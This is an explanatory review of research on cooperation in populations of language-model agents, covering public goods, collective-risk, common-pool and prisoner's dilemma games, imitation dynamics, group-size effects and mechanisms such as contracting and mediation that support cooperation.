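# Cooperation in large populations of language-model agents: measurement, partner selection and counterfactual tests

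## The games, the populations and the measures of cooperation

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, and then acts on the reply. Agents working for different people often draw on the same calendar, budget or server. Research on cooperation in populations of agents concerns cases where each agent can do better for its own user by taking more or giving less, but everyone ends up worse off if most agents do so. Researchers use games from economics and models of long-run change from evolutionary biology. Most of the experiments with language models date from 2025 and 2026.

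Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a typical case. Many AI assistants, each run by a different user, send requests to one online service through its API (the interface other programs use to call it), and the service can handle only so many requests at a time. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can helps its user and slows the service only slightly for the rest. If most assistants do this, the service throttles them all, and everybody waits longer than if all had held back. The assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot communicate, so they cannot agree on a quota. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

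Overuse by automated programs already disrupts real services. In June the code-hosting site SourceHut (2026) reported that crawlers collecting training data for language models had made its service unstable. It switched off many of its web pages to keep the load manageable, which disrupted ordinary users. Crawlers are not personal assistants, but the problem is the same in that overuse of shared capacity harms bystanders.

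*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports an experiment on a situation much like the API case. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and all the jobs drew on one overnight budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that was too small to cover them. With Claude Opus 5, teams of separate agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best achievable value, while a single agent serving every user reached 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Much of the gap seems to come from inaction rather than greed, so a poor group result is not in itself evidence that agents defected. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

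Crowding can also arise without a conflict of interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents, each with one job, choose between two servers. In one set of runs, nine jobs remained at the last decision, when one server could finish six and the other two. In all 24 runs in which agents using Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the larger server was working again, all nine chose it, so six jobs were finished when eight could have been. Any one of them would have done better by switching, because the smaller server was sure to finish its job and the larger one offered a six-in-nine chance. Switching would also have helped the group, so this was a coordination problem, and telling the agents to be less selfish would not help.

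### Four games

Experimenters measure cooperation by reducing such situations to games with a few possible actions and known payoffs. Four games recur in studies of language models.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs. Both players receive the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect, while a lone defector receives the temptation T and a lone cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, sets T, R, P and S to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting then earns a player one point more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector),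 so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

The public goods game extends this to any number of players. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The contributions grow by a factor k, and everyone receives an equal share of the result, including those who gave nothing. With c contributors, the payoffs are

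- contributor: k × c / n
- defector: k × c / n + 1

Willis and colleagues give an example with six players and k = 2. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. If three contribute, they get 1 each and the free-riders get 2 each. Each contributed unit creates two units for the group but returns only a third of a unit to the player who gave it. The dilemma holds whenever k is between 1 and n.

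Willis and colleagues keep k at 2 for groups of every size, so for each unit contributed, a contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing a unit therefore nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. As a result, any comparison of small and large groups under these settings varies the temptation not to contribute as well as the group size.

The collective-risk game adds a threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which six people started with 40 euros each and put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the experiment. Most groups missed the target, and only about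 half reached it even when the probability of loss was 90%.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave the same game to language models. Write x for a player's total contribution and p for the probability of disaster. The expected payoffs are

- target reached: 40 − x
- target missed: (1 − p) × (40 − x)

If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each player expects 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The two options have equal expected payoffs when the risk is 50%. Below that, the group is better off paying nothing, so generous contributions are wasted and don't help the others. Above it, the group should pay exactly 120. But at any risk below 100%, a player who pays less than a groupmate has a higher expected payoff than that groupmate, whether or not the group succeeds.

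Willis and colleagues use a simpler version, in which each player either contributes or keeps one unit, and everyone receives a benefit k if at least m players contribute. If two of four players contribute, with a threshold of two and a benefit of 2, the contributors get 2 each and the other two get 3. This game fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because a player does better by contributing when exactly one of the other three contributes, getting 2 instead of 1. The players' difficulty is partly the temptation to keep their unit and partly settling who should contribute.

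In the common-pool resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a forest or a fishery. In Willis and colleagues' version, n players share a stock of size S. A restrained player takes S / (2n), and an intensive harvester takes S / n. The remaining stock, M, then grows by 2M × (1 − M / K), up to the capacity K. Suppose four players share a full stock of 16. If all show restraint, each takes 2, the remaining 8 regrow to 16, and the harvest can continue indefinitely. If all harvest intensively, each takes 4 and nothing is left to regrow.

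The dilemma is clearer when one player overharvests only once. If that player takes 4 while the others take 2, the stock regrows only to 13.5. If everybody then shows restraint, the stock recovers, but each player loses about 0.7 in total from smaller harvests in the meantime. The player who overharvested is still about 1.3 ahead, and the other three have lost about 2.1 between them.

Games with the same name can differ considerably. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a common-pool game, but with one language model, one scripted partner, at most five rounds and a collapse threshold below which the stock never recovers.

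### Populations and the agents in them

The population is all the agents in a study, and a group is the set of agents that play one game together. Agents in a population of several hundred may play only in groups of four, so population size alone is a poor guide to the situation any one agent faces.

Agents also differ in how often they query a model. Huynh and colleagues use per-round agents, which query the model for each decision and show it the game's history so far. Willis and colleagues use written strategies, in which a model describes a plan once, the same model turns the plan into code, and the code plays every round. This makes groups of up to 256 agents practical. A written strategy can react to what others do, but it cannot revise its plan if the plan turns out to be bad. One that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the public goods game cooperates in the first round and whenever at least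 half of its opponents cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise, it cooperates with a lower probability.

### Cooperation rate and welfare efficiency

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports this rate for people and several models. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions.

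A cooperation rate depends on which choices are counted. Willis and colleagues test each written strategy against every sequence of moves that three opponents could make over seven rounds and average the results, although many of those sequences would seldom come up in play. By that method, the strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the public goods game under instructions such as "altruistic" have a cooperation rate of 68%. That figure doesn't measure how often agents cooperate when they play one another.

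Welfare efficiency concerns results instead of choices. It is the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible total and 1 the highest:

efficiency = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

In the public goods game the two measures coincide. The total payoff in a round is n + (k − 1) × c, which rises by the same amount with every contributor, so the efficiency is simply c / n. The collective-risk game is different. These are the possible outcomes of one round with four players, a threshold of two, a benefit of 2 to everyone and 1 kept by each defector:

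| Cooperators | Cooperation rate | Total payoff | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 1/7 (0.14) |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 9 | 6/7 (0.86) |
| 4 | 100% | 8 | 5/7 (0.71) |

A group with one cooperator ends up poorer than a group with none, because the cooperator gives up a unit and the disaster still happens. Two cooperators are enough to prevent it, so a third and fourth each give up a unit without adding any benefit. A group with a 100% cooperation rate therefore does worse than one in which half the players defect. The common-pool game has a milder version of this effect. Its total is highest when the players show restraint in every round but the last and then take everything, so four players who show restraint in all 20 rounds reach an efficiency of about 0.95.

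The measures also give different results when players must give up some of their payoff to enforce cooperation. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) modelled 50 simulated players (not language models) in the prisoner's dilemma, some of whom would give up payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward produced higher total payoffs in most cases because punishing lowers the payoffs of both parties.

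Different studies do not always use the same scale for their scores. Tewolde and colleagues set 0 at the payoff when everyone defects and 1 at the payoff when everyone cooperates, so scores can fall outside that range. On their scale, the best outcome in the table would score 1.5 and the worst −0.25.

### How strategies spread

A single game shows how a given set of agents behaves, but users can change their agents. Payoff-biased imitation is a process in which agents or their users copy those who earn more. In the usual model, an agent looks at one other agent picked at random and copies that agent's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics:

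p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the other agent's payoff minus one's own, and β sets how strongly the gap affects copying. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that a β near zero makes copying close to a coin toss, while a very large β makes agents copy anyone who earns more, however small the gap. At intermediate values, agents sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own.

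Willis and colleagues set β = 1 and scale payoffs from 0 to 1. The probability that one agent copies another is then 0.50 when the two earn the same and 0.73 when the other agent has the largest possible advantage. An agent with the highest possible payoff would still copy one with the lowest 27% of the time. In the four-player public goods game with k = 2, a player who always defects earns more than a groupmate who always cooperates by half of the payoff range, so the cooperator would copy the defector with a probability of 0.62. This pressure to copy higher earners is mild at each step, but it can add up over many generations.

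Huynh and colleagues also use β = 1, but they leave payoffs in the game's own units, and each player starts with 40 units. A lead of two units gives a copying probability of 0.88, and a lead of ten makes copying almost certain. The same β therefore means much stronger selection in their study, so comparing the two studies requires knowing the payoff scale as well.

The imitators in both models represent people who switch to a more successful assistant, not language models that become selfish on their own. People may switch differently in practice, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

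Replicator dynamics is a deterministic model of how strategies spread in very large populations. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population average. Tewolde and colleagues run the model for 1,000 steps on a population that starts with equal shares of six language models.

### Partner selection and counterfactual comparison

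The games so far have used random matching, which pairs or groups agents regardless of their conduct. Partner selection is any rule that lets agents choose, refuse or drop those they interact with. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whom everybody refuses cannot collect the temptation payoff, and cooperators can earn more than defectors if assortment (how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator) is high enough. For partner selection to produce that assortment, agents must know something about how others have behaved and choose on that basis. The anonymous assistants on the shared API lack that knowledge. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a study of how language-model agents pick collaborators by personality, points out that selection comes before any joint work and so determines which teams exist. Conscientious agents in that study mostly recruited vigilant and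 open partners rather than other conscientious agents. A preference of that sort could leave cooperators no more likely to meet one another than under random matching.

To find out why agents cooperated, rather than how often, researchers use a counterfactual comparison, which sets what happened beside what would have happened had one thing been different. In the server experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, code fixed the opening rounds so that every run reached the same point with the same history. The runs then split into two branches, identical except that agents in one branch also saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server. With the record, the share of agents choosing that server rose from 25% to 100% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 18% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Because both branches had the same history, the record is the only systematic difference that could account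 for the change. Running a simulation twice would not isolate the effect as cleanly, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For that reason, *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) and *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) both rely on replay, which means restarting a saved simulation from a chosen point, with or without a change.

### Four views

There are four competing views of the evidence. The most pessimistic is that large populations drift into defection, because defectors earn more than the cooperators around them and users copy whatever earns more. A second is that the rules of interaction determine whether agents cooperate, and that models which defect in a one-off game will cooperate once repetition, contracts or a trusted mediator make cooperation more rewarding. A third emphasises partner selection, since agents have a reason to cooperate,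 even without enforcement, when they can leave defectors and stay with cooperators. The sceptical view is that much of the cooperation measured so far reflects the prompt and the models' default behaviour, and would change if experimenters worded the agents' goals differently.

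## The case that cooperation fails in large populations

The pessimistic view is that users will gradually switch to selfish assistants because those earn more for them. When groups are small, a few considerate assistants sometimes land in the same group and do so well together that other users copy them, which counteracts the shift. In large groups this almost never happens, so the shift continues. Willis and colleagues have run the fullest test of this argument on language models. The current version of their study covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games.

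### From an attitude to a program

Willis and colleagues assume that users will not want to approve every request an assistant makes, and will give it a general attitude instead. They elicit a collective attitude with the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and a selfish one with "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". In the prompt, they describe the game, ask for a strategy with the given attitude, and warn that the opponents will be independent strategies from other AI systems, but they do not define the attitude word. After each round, players learn how many of their opponents cooperated but not which ones.

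Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude and game and turned them into Python code, for 9,216 programs in all. The code takes the number of players as a parameter, so the same program can play in a group of 4 or 256.

GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game (the one closest to the average of its set) cooperates in the first round, then cooperates whenever at least half of the group, itself included, did so in the previous round. The most typical selfish strategy also cooperates at times, but under stricter conditions. It defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates if at least half of its opponents cooperated in each of the previous two rounds and the number cooperating is not falling. After two consecutive rounds of low cooperation, it defects for the rest of the game.

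### Behavioural fingerprints

To compare thousands of such programs, Willis and colleagues use the same test as for cooperation rates, which covers every course that a four-player game of seven rounds can take. Each round has four possible observations (0, 1, 2 or 3 cooperating opponents). There is one possible history before the first round, four before the second, 16 before the third, and 4,096 before the seventh:

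1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

A strategy's fingerprint is a list of 5,461 numbers, each giving the probability that the strategy cooperates after one of those histories. Two programs that behave identically have the same fingerprint, even if their code differs.

The main distance measure takes the distance between the average fingerprints of two sets of strategies and divides it by the typical spread within the sets. A value of 0 means the two sets behave alike on average, and a value of 3 means the gap between them is three times the usual variation among strategies written under the same instruction. The February 2026 version of the study, which tested six mostly older models, added two measures of variety within a set, the average distance between pairs of strategies and the number of independent ways in which they differ.

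These distances can be used to check whether the four words for an attitude produce one attitude. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the public goods game, the "altruistic" strategies lie 0.63 from the other collective strategies and 3.09 from the selfish ones. In the public goods and collective-risk games, every word produces strategies closer to the rest of its own set than to the opposing set, for all three models. The exception is the word "collective" in the common-pool game, where all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish set than to the rest of the collective set. The two attitudes are therefore less distinct in that game, and its results for "collective" users partly reflect programs that harvest much as selfish ones do.

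The models also differ in how much the instruction changes their strategies. In the collective-risk game, the distance between the strategies written for each attitude word and those written for the opposite attitude ranges from 1.6 to 3.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but only from 1.1 to 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Of the three models, Gemini writes the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones. Its selfish strategies are also far more likely to cooperate in the first round than those of the other models. Nearly all of each model's selfish strategies defect in the last round, when no opponent can respond.

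### Mixed groups of one model

The second analysis, self-play, groups strategies from a single model and varies how many are selfish. Willis and colleagues intend it as a check for developers. A robust model would keep welfare high even when many users ask for selfish conduct, because its selfish strategies would cooperate when that benefits them and its collective strategies would be hard to exploit.

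The published code of the typical strategies makes it possible to work out how a small group breaks down. These are the expected welfare efficiencies over 20 rounds of the public goods game, with four players and a multiplier of 2, when a group contains only copies of one model's typical collective and typical selfish program:

| Selfish programs in the group | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
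| 0 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 96% | 86% |
| 2 of 4 | 93% | 36% |
| 3 of 4 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 of 4 | 0% | 0% |

Cooperation among the GPT programs collapses when the number of collective members falls from two to one. With two, half of the group cooperates from the start, the selfish pair joins in from the third round, and cooperation is lower only in the opening and closing rounds. With one, less than half of the group cooperates in the first round, and nobody cooperates again. Among the Claude programs, cooperation declines earlier as collective members become fewer. Claude's typical collective program keeps cooperating with a probability of 70% when one opponent in three has cooperated, and 25% when none has. Some cooperation therefore survives among selfish opponents, but it gradually declines in mixed groups.

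In the study's own results, which average over many strategies, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is the most robust model, especially in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the first round, when a selfish program that cooperates gives its opponents something to reciprocate. If every program waits for another to cooperate first, cooperation never starts. In the common-pool game, Gemini does well in small groups even when every member is selfish. In the collective-risk game with 64 players, the three models perform similarly once most strategies are selfish, because the group never reaches the threshold.

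In the February version, groups made up entirely of selfish (then called "exploitative") Claude Haiku 4.5 strategies received the lowest possible payoff in the public goods game. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, welfare rose above the level of an all-selfish group only when a majority of members were collective. DeepSeek R1 did well with no collective members because its supposedly exploitative strategies cooperated. Most models did worse in larger groups, though selfishness was not always the cause. In the collective-risk game, GPT-5 Mini failed badly at 16 players and above, partly because some of its programs assumed a rota in which, for example, even-numbered players contribute in even-numbered rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules and the other programs did not follow them, so the rota programs defected to punish opponents for missing their turns.

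The programs' code implies that larger groups can sometimes cooperate more than smaller ones. Claude's typical selfish program becomes willing to cooperate once two opponents have cooperated, whatever the size of the group, and then cooperates with a probability close to the share of the group that did. That threshold is two of the three opponents in a group of four, but only two of 63 in a group of 64. When a group of 64 is split evenly between Claude's typical collective and typical selfish programs, cooperation dips in the second round, recovers in the third, and passes 90% within about eight rounds. In an evenly split group of four, it hovers around 36%. The fingerprints would not show this difference because they cover only four-player games.

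### Selection among 512 users

The third analysis lets the mixture itself change. Each of 512 users starts with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes, and gets a program from the matching set. In every generation, users play four games in randomly formed groups. They then compare their payoffs with those of other users and copy them according to the Fermi rule. Willis and colleagues report these welfare efficiencies:

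| Group size | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

The population is the same size in both rows, so the results are about how many agents share one resource, not how many agents there are in total.

The researchers repeated the simulations with 16 games per generation instead of four to see whether more mixing would change the outcome. Efficiency changed by at most two percentage points. In those runs, collective users made up 40%, 19% and 54% of the population in the three games at group size 4, and 10%, 9% and 20% at group size 64. In the large groups, users of GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish attitude came to make up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective-risk game.

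The fall in the share of collective users explains only part of the fall in welfare. In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the cooperation rate. In groups of four, the rate was 63% and 40% of users were collective. Even if every collective program had cooperated in every round, the selfish programs must have cooperated in at least 38% of their choices. In groups of 64, the rate was 4% and 10% of users were collective. Even if all the cooperation came from collective programs, they cooperated in no more than about 40% of their choices. Programs of both kinds respond to the behaviour they observe, so a change in the mix also changes the behaviour of programs whose users did not switch.

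The 23% efficiency in the collective-risk game makes cooperation look more successful than it was. With 64 players, the worst outcome is a total of 33, when 31 contribute and miss the threshold by one. The best is a total of 160, when exactly 32 contribute. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps one unit and the total is 64, which gives an efficiency of (64 − 33) / (160 − 33), or 24%. The evolved population therefore did very slightly worse than one in which nobody ever contributes, because a few users contributed without getting any benefit.

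### Group selection

Willis and colleagues explain the gap between the two group sizes by group selection, in which a trait that loses within each group can still spread because groups with more of it do better. Suppose half of the users are collective. A randomly formed group of four then has a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of being entirely collective. The 512 users form 128 groups at a time, so about eight groups will be entirely collective, and their members will earn noticeably more than most users. For a group of 64, the chance is about 5 in 10²⁰. Every large group is close to the population average, so none stands out as worth copying.

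The argument does not require groups to be entirely collective. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical programs cooperate whenever at least half of the group is collective. If 40% of users run the collective program and 60% the selfish one, 52% of groups of four meet that condition, but only about 6% of groups of 64 do. In the small groups, a collective user earns about 34 units over 20 rounds on average and a selfish user about 27, so imitation favours the collective program. In the large groups, a collective user earns about 21 units and a selfish user about half a unit more, so imitation favours the selfish program.

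The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* draws a distinction from evolutionary biology that helps to explain the reversal. A strong altruist does worse than its groupmates and worse than if it had been selfish. A weak altruist also does worse than its groupmates, but better than if it had been selfish. Weak altruism can spread when groups form at random, but strong altruism can spread only if altruists find one another. In a group with two collective and two selfish GPT programs, the collective users earn 37 units each and the selfish users 40. If one collective user turned selfish, the group would be less than half collective and that user would earn 20.5, so the collective program is a weak altruist here. In a group of 64, one user's choice seldom decides whether the group reaches half, so in most groups the collective program is a strong altruist and cannot spread when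 groups form at random.

Theory suggested that cooperation fails in large groups before anyone tested language models. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* simulated reciprocal strategies, which return cooperation for cooperation, in repeated games with many players. In small groups, these strategies fared much as they do in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, but their success depended critically on group size. Reciprocity deters defection by threatening to withhold cooperation, but in a group of 64, withholding it punishes all 63 other players for one player's defection and hardly hurts the defector.

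### Size and incentive change together

The comparison between groups of 4 and 64 has a serious weakness as evidence about group size. With the public goods multiplier fixed at 2, the private gain from defecting, 1 − 2/n, rises from 0.50 in a group of 4 to 0.97 in a group of 64. The design does not separate the effect of this larger gain from the effect of group size.

Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, explain why an experimenter cannot avoid the choice. As a public goods group grows, either the multiplier can stay fixed or the private return on a contribution can, but not both. They then tried both options with 390 people in groups of two or five, who played 31 rounds. These are the cooperation rates:

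| Starting condition | Groups of 2 | Groups of 5, same multiplier | Groups of 5, same private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit (multiplier 1.2) | 35% | 16% | 60% |
| High benefit (multiplier 1.6) | 63% | 24% | 61% |

Larger groups cooperated less when the multiplier was fixed. When the private return was fixed, they cooperated more than smaller groups if the benefit was low and about as much if it was high. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* reports a similar contrast. Groups of forty provided a public good more efficiently than groups of four when the benefit of full cooperation grew with the group, but pairs cooperated more than groups of eleven in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the benefit stayed the same. Those results are for people, and written strategies may respond differently, but they show that whether larger groups cooperate less depends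 on how payoffs change with group size.

The February version tested a multiplier of 3 in self-play, with results very similar to those for 2. But a multiplier of 3 leaves the private gain from defecting at 0.95 in a group of 64. To match the incentive in the group of four, the multiplier would have to be 32. The typical GPT programs ignore the multiplier, so they would play exactly as before, but the payoffs would change. With 40% of users collective, a collective user in a group of 64 would now earn about a quarter more than a selfish one. Imitation would then favor collective users instead of selfish ones, though only weakly, because the lead is small relative to the range of possible payoffs. The pessimistic result at size 64 therefore depends on the fixed multiplier, at least for this pair of programs.

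The other two games have a similar problem. In the common-pool game, a player who overharvests once later loses about 0.7 units as a result in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, where the other players absorb nearly all of the damage. In the collective-risk game, a contribution benefits the contributor only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If every other player has a 50% chance of contributing, this happens 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% of the time in a group of 64.

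A fixed multiplier is a reasonable model of a fixed capacity divided among its users, such as the rate-limited API, because each user bears a smaller share of the harm it causes as the number of users grows. It is a poor model of goods that one agent can use without leaving less for the others, such as a shared list of malicious websites, because the return to each contributor need not shrink as more agents join. The result at size 64 is therefore best read as a finding about large groups whose members each bear almost none of the harm from their own defection. It is unknown how much of the fall from 65% to 4% comes from group size alone.

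Group size can change how language-model agents behave even when their incentives stay the same. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can amplify the models' individual biases, create new ones or override individual preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. The study cannot show that large groups defect, because its agents only had to coordinate and had no incentive to free-ride. The researchers also deliberately removed real-world context from the task, according to City St George's, a London university. Still, the findings are a reason not to extrapolate a trend from groups of 4 through 64 agents to larger groups, since the kind of behaviour may change as groups grow.

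Adding agents to the population without enlarging the groups can help cooperation. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk experiments with groups of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least when the population was a single group, but when the population was 30 and the risk was moderate or high, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

### Other conditions behind the result

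When agents are anonymous and see only the number of cooperators, they cannot build reputations, return favours to the agents that did them, or refuse to deal with known defectors. This anonymity is a design assumption, since many real services could identify heavy users. It is probably not the whole explanation for the failure of cooperation. The prompt in the February version told models that players could see one another's past actions, and efficiency in groups of 64 was still only 12%, 20% and 5% in the three games. That version also used different models and a different copying rule, so the comparison is loose.

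The February simulations suggest that good outcomes in groups of four depend on the set-up, although groups of 64 did poorly in both versions of the simulations. In the February version, the 64 highest earners kept their choices and everybody else copied others in proportion to payoff. In the public goods game, even groups of four ended at 20% efficiency, and selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most common choice at the end of all 100 runs. But in the common-pool game, collective users of one model or another prevailed in all 100 runs with groups of four.

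Selection strength, the β in the Fermi rule, matters too. Willis and colleagues varied it from a quarter of its usual value to four times that value, with four games per generation:

| Group size and β | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, β = 0.25 | 71% (53% collective) | 67% (26%) | 83% (61%) |
| 4, β = 4 | 49% (18%) | 56% (24%) | 94% (12%) |
| 64, β = 0.25 | 19% (23%) | 26% (24%) | 24% (36%) |
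| 64, β = 4 | 1% (4%) | 24% (3%) | 8% (6%) |

Stronger selection generally leaves fewer collective users, as the pessimistic argument predicts. The gap between small and large groups persists at every setting, but its size varies, and nobody has measured how readily people switch assistants in response to a given advantage. In the common-pool game with groups of four, efficiency rises to 94% while the collective share falls to 12%, because strong selection favours selfish Gemini strategies, which make up 87% of the population and manage the stock well in small groups. A population of nominally selfish agents can therefore do very well, so the number of users who asked for selfish conduct predicts welfare poorly.

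The models are also the small, cheap ones in their families, and Willis and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort. The rota failures suggest that some of the losses come from poor strategic thinking, which a stronger model might avoid, though it might equally write a better exploiter. The programs also cannot revise their plans or communicate, so a strategy written once may not be a good stand-in for an agent that decides afresh each round. As Paliskara and colleagues point out about game experiments in general, the score is a game payoff rather than a result a user would recognise, such as a finished job.

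Willis and colleagues accept most of these limits. They reply that their analysis is structural, identifying which way competition pushes under stated conditions without predicting how often real assistants will defect or how soon. On that reading, the result applies when agents are anonymous, groups are random, the burden of using a resource falls almost entirely on others, and users copy whoever earns more. A designer who expects all four conditions to hold has good reason to change at least one before opening a shared service to large numbers of agents.

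## The case that the rules of interaction decide whether agents cooperate

The operator of a shared service usually cannot change the goals of other people's agents, but can often change the rules under which those agents interact. On the second view, changing the rules is enough to make the agents cooperate, even if their goals stay the same.

The main evidence is CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They kept the models and games fixed and varied only the rules. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. All played as per-round agents. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions A0 and A1 to avoid suggestive words like "cooperate". The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

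One of the four dilemmas was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were:

- Public goods: three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so a contributor gets back half of each unit it gives.
- Traveler's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Against a price of 5, charging 4 earns 6 instead of 5, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
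- Trust game: an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner who quadruples it decides whether to share. Both get 10 if the investor trusts and the partner shares, and both get 4 if neither does. A trusted partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

With no mechanism, the average score was 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit about 80% of the time.

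### Four mechanisms, step by step

Tewolde and colleagues count a change of rules as a cooperation mechanism only if players can still act as they could before and the change adds no payoff from outside, so subsidies don't qualify. Neither does letting agents talk beforehand without binding commitments, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever anyone has promised.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. So an agent can reward or punish its partner directly.

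Under reputation, the game also has an 80% chance of continuing, but each agent gets new random partners every round and sees their records. In the simpler version, the agent sees each partner's own recent games. In the richer version, it also sees what the partner's earlier opponents had done before playing that partner, what their opponents had done, and so on.

Mediation lets an agent hand its move to a third party. Each agent proposes a mediator, a public rule that sets the action for agents who delegate, based on how many do. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes takes effect. Each agent then either delegates or chooses its own action.

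Suppose the winning mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. These are one player's payoffs:

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. This depends on the mediator cooperating only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated when only one player delegated, the other could defect and earn 3.

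Contracting changes the payoffs themselves. Each agent proposes a payment for each action, to or from the other players, and the agents vote as they do for mediators. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it. Suppose it requires a defector to pay the other player 2:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

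Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, no payment is made. Defecting earned one extra point in the original game, so a payment of 1 would only make the two choices equal, and 2 is the smallest whole-number payment that makes cooperating the better choice.

### Why selfish agents could cooperate under all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation among entirely selfish players. The proof uses Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its strategy alone, and subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires this to hold from every point that play could reach, including points after somebody has broken an agreement. This stricter condition rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

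The theorem applies to any simultaneous-move game that has a Nash equilibrium (such as everyone defecting) and another combination of actions that gives every player a higher payoff (such as everyone cooperating). Players can obtain the higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracting. They can also do so under repetition, or under reputation with the richer histories, if another round is likely enough.

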